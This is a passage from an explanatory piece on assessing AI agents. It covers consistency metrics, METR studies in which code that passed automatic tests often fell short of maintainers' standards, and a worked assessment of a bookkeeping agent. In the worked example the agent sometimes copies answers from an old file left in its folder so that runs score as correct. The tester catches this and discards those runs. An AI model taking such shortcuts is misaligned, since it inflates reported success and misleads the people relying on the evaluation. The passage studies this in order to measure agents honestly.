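This score equals 1 if the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 if it passes half the time. A model that never passes a task therefore gets a perfect score for consistency. If a later model passes it in three runs out of five, the score drops to 0.04, although any user would prefer the later model. Rabanser and colleagues chose this formula to keep consistency separate from accuracy, which is useful for deciding whether to trust an agent with a particular task. But slow growth in the overall score is then partly to be expected while models are learning to do new tasks some of the time. For a buyer, the chance that the agent succeeds every time is a better guide because it depends on both accuracy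 and consistency.

The tests also used only one scaffold for each set of tasks. They included only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. On all 50, the models had seemed less accurate and more overconfident because some correct results were counted as wrong due to errors in the answer key.

### What counts as success

The size of a composition gap also depends on what the tester accepts as a finished job. METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) compared two definitions of "finished" on 18 real tasks from large open-source software projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a basic scaffold, passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the model's submissions by hand and found none that a project could have accepted as it stood.

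Four of the 15 submissions had passed the automatic tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. One had a fault in its main function that the automatic tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix such a submission, about a third of the time the original developers took to do the tasks from scratch.

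The automatic score didn't show that the work was incomplete. But a strict definition of success can also create a gap between results on the steps and on the whole task that has nothing to do with combining steps. If the step tests cover only writing the code, and the whole task also requires documentation, the agent can pass every step and still fail the whole task because of the documentation. METR's study doesn't show whether the model could have written good documentation if asked. The comparison is fair only if the step tests cover every requirement of the whole task.

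In March 2026, METR published a larger study that used the projects' own standards. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 proposed changes (pull requests) written by AI. The five models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore counted a model with a 34% approval rate as reaching 50% of the human standard. On this scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Without the human comparison, the difference would have been 35 points, partly because of the maintainers' strictness or inconsistency.

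The models in the March study did much better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had in August, but the definition of success had also changed. In March, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, the one fault that all four otherwise successful submissions had shared in August. The tasks and most of the models were different too, so comparing the two results doesn't measure progress.

METR's study is evidence of how the models perform by default, and METR doesn't claim that they were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer normally gets comments and revises the work, and METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems. A buyer who plans to accept code without review should take the result seriously, although newer models may do better. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities should give it less weight, because an attacker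 doesn't need tidy code.

### A worked assessment

Suppose a company wants an agent to prepare monthly accounts for small shops. A tester has records for 80 past months, with correct accounts for each. The tester uses 40 months to study the agent and keeps the other 40 for a final test. The agent succeeds on a month only if every figure and every required part of the report is right.

The tester first gives the agent each step alone, with correct input, ten times for each of the first 40 months.

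| Step | Success alone |
|---|---|
| Read the amounts from invoices and receipts | 99% |
| Match them to bank payments | 97% |
| Assign each to the right account | 98% |
| Calculate the tax due | 99% |
| Write the report | 96% |

Multiplying the average rates gives 89%. Multiplying each month's rates together and then averaging the results gives 90%, which is the expected rate if combining the steps doesn't make the agent any worse at them.

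The agent then attempts each whole month five times and gets 104 of 200 runs right. The tester reads the records and finds that in four of the correct runs the agent copied the answers from an old file left in the folder, which leaves 100 real successes, or 50%. With months rather than runs as the sample, the 95% confidence interval is about 41% to 59%, so small independent errors can't explain the shortfall. Quadrupling the token budget raises the rate by only one percentage point, and the tester finds no faulty tasks.

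Next come three diagnostic tests, each with 200 new runs.

| Change | Success on the whole month |
|---|---|
| No change | 50% |
| Supply correct amounts and matched payments | 54% |
| Keep a complete list of tasks in view | 57% |
| Keep the list in view and refuse the first two attempts to finish | 83% |

Giving the agent correct input for the last three steps hardly helps, even though those steps should succeed together about 93% of the time, so mistakes in the first two steps can't be the main problem. The list makes little difference by itself, so the agent probably isn't just forgetting what to do. Refusing to let it finish makes a large difference. In most of the runs this rescued, the agent used the extra turns to enter invoices it had not yet touched, rather than just recheck its sums, so the main fault is that it stops too early.

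The tester chose this repair after seeing the results, so it needs a test on new material. On the 40 months held back, the agent gets 48% of runs right by default and 78% with the list and the refusals. With that help, it gets 20 of the 40 months right in all five runs.

It would be wrong to tell the company that the agent prepares accounts with 96% to 99% accuracy, which is true only of the steps. It would also be wrong to say that the agent can't do the job. A forecaster could reasonably expect a large improvement if the developer fixes the early stopping, but that is a prediction about a future version. A justified claim about this one would read:

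The test used 40 months of records from small shops, with five runs per month and a limit of 8 million tokens per run. By default, this version of the agent prepared completely correct accounts in 48% of runs. With a list of tasks in view and software that rejected its first two attempts to finish, it did so in 78% of runs, and for half of the months it succeeded in all five. It can do each step correctly at least 96% of the time when given correct input. Stopping early appears to cause most of its default failures. An accountant should check every month's accounts, because even with this help about one run in five contained an error. The test did not cover other kinds of business or records with missing invoices.
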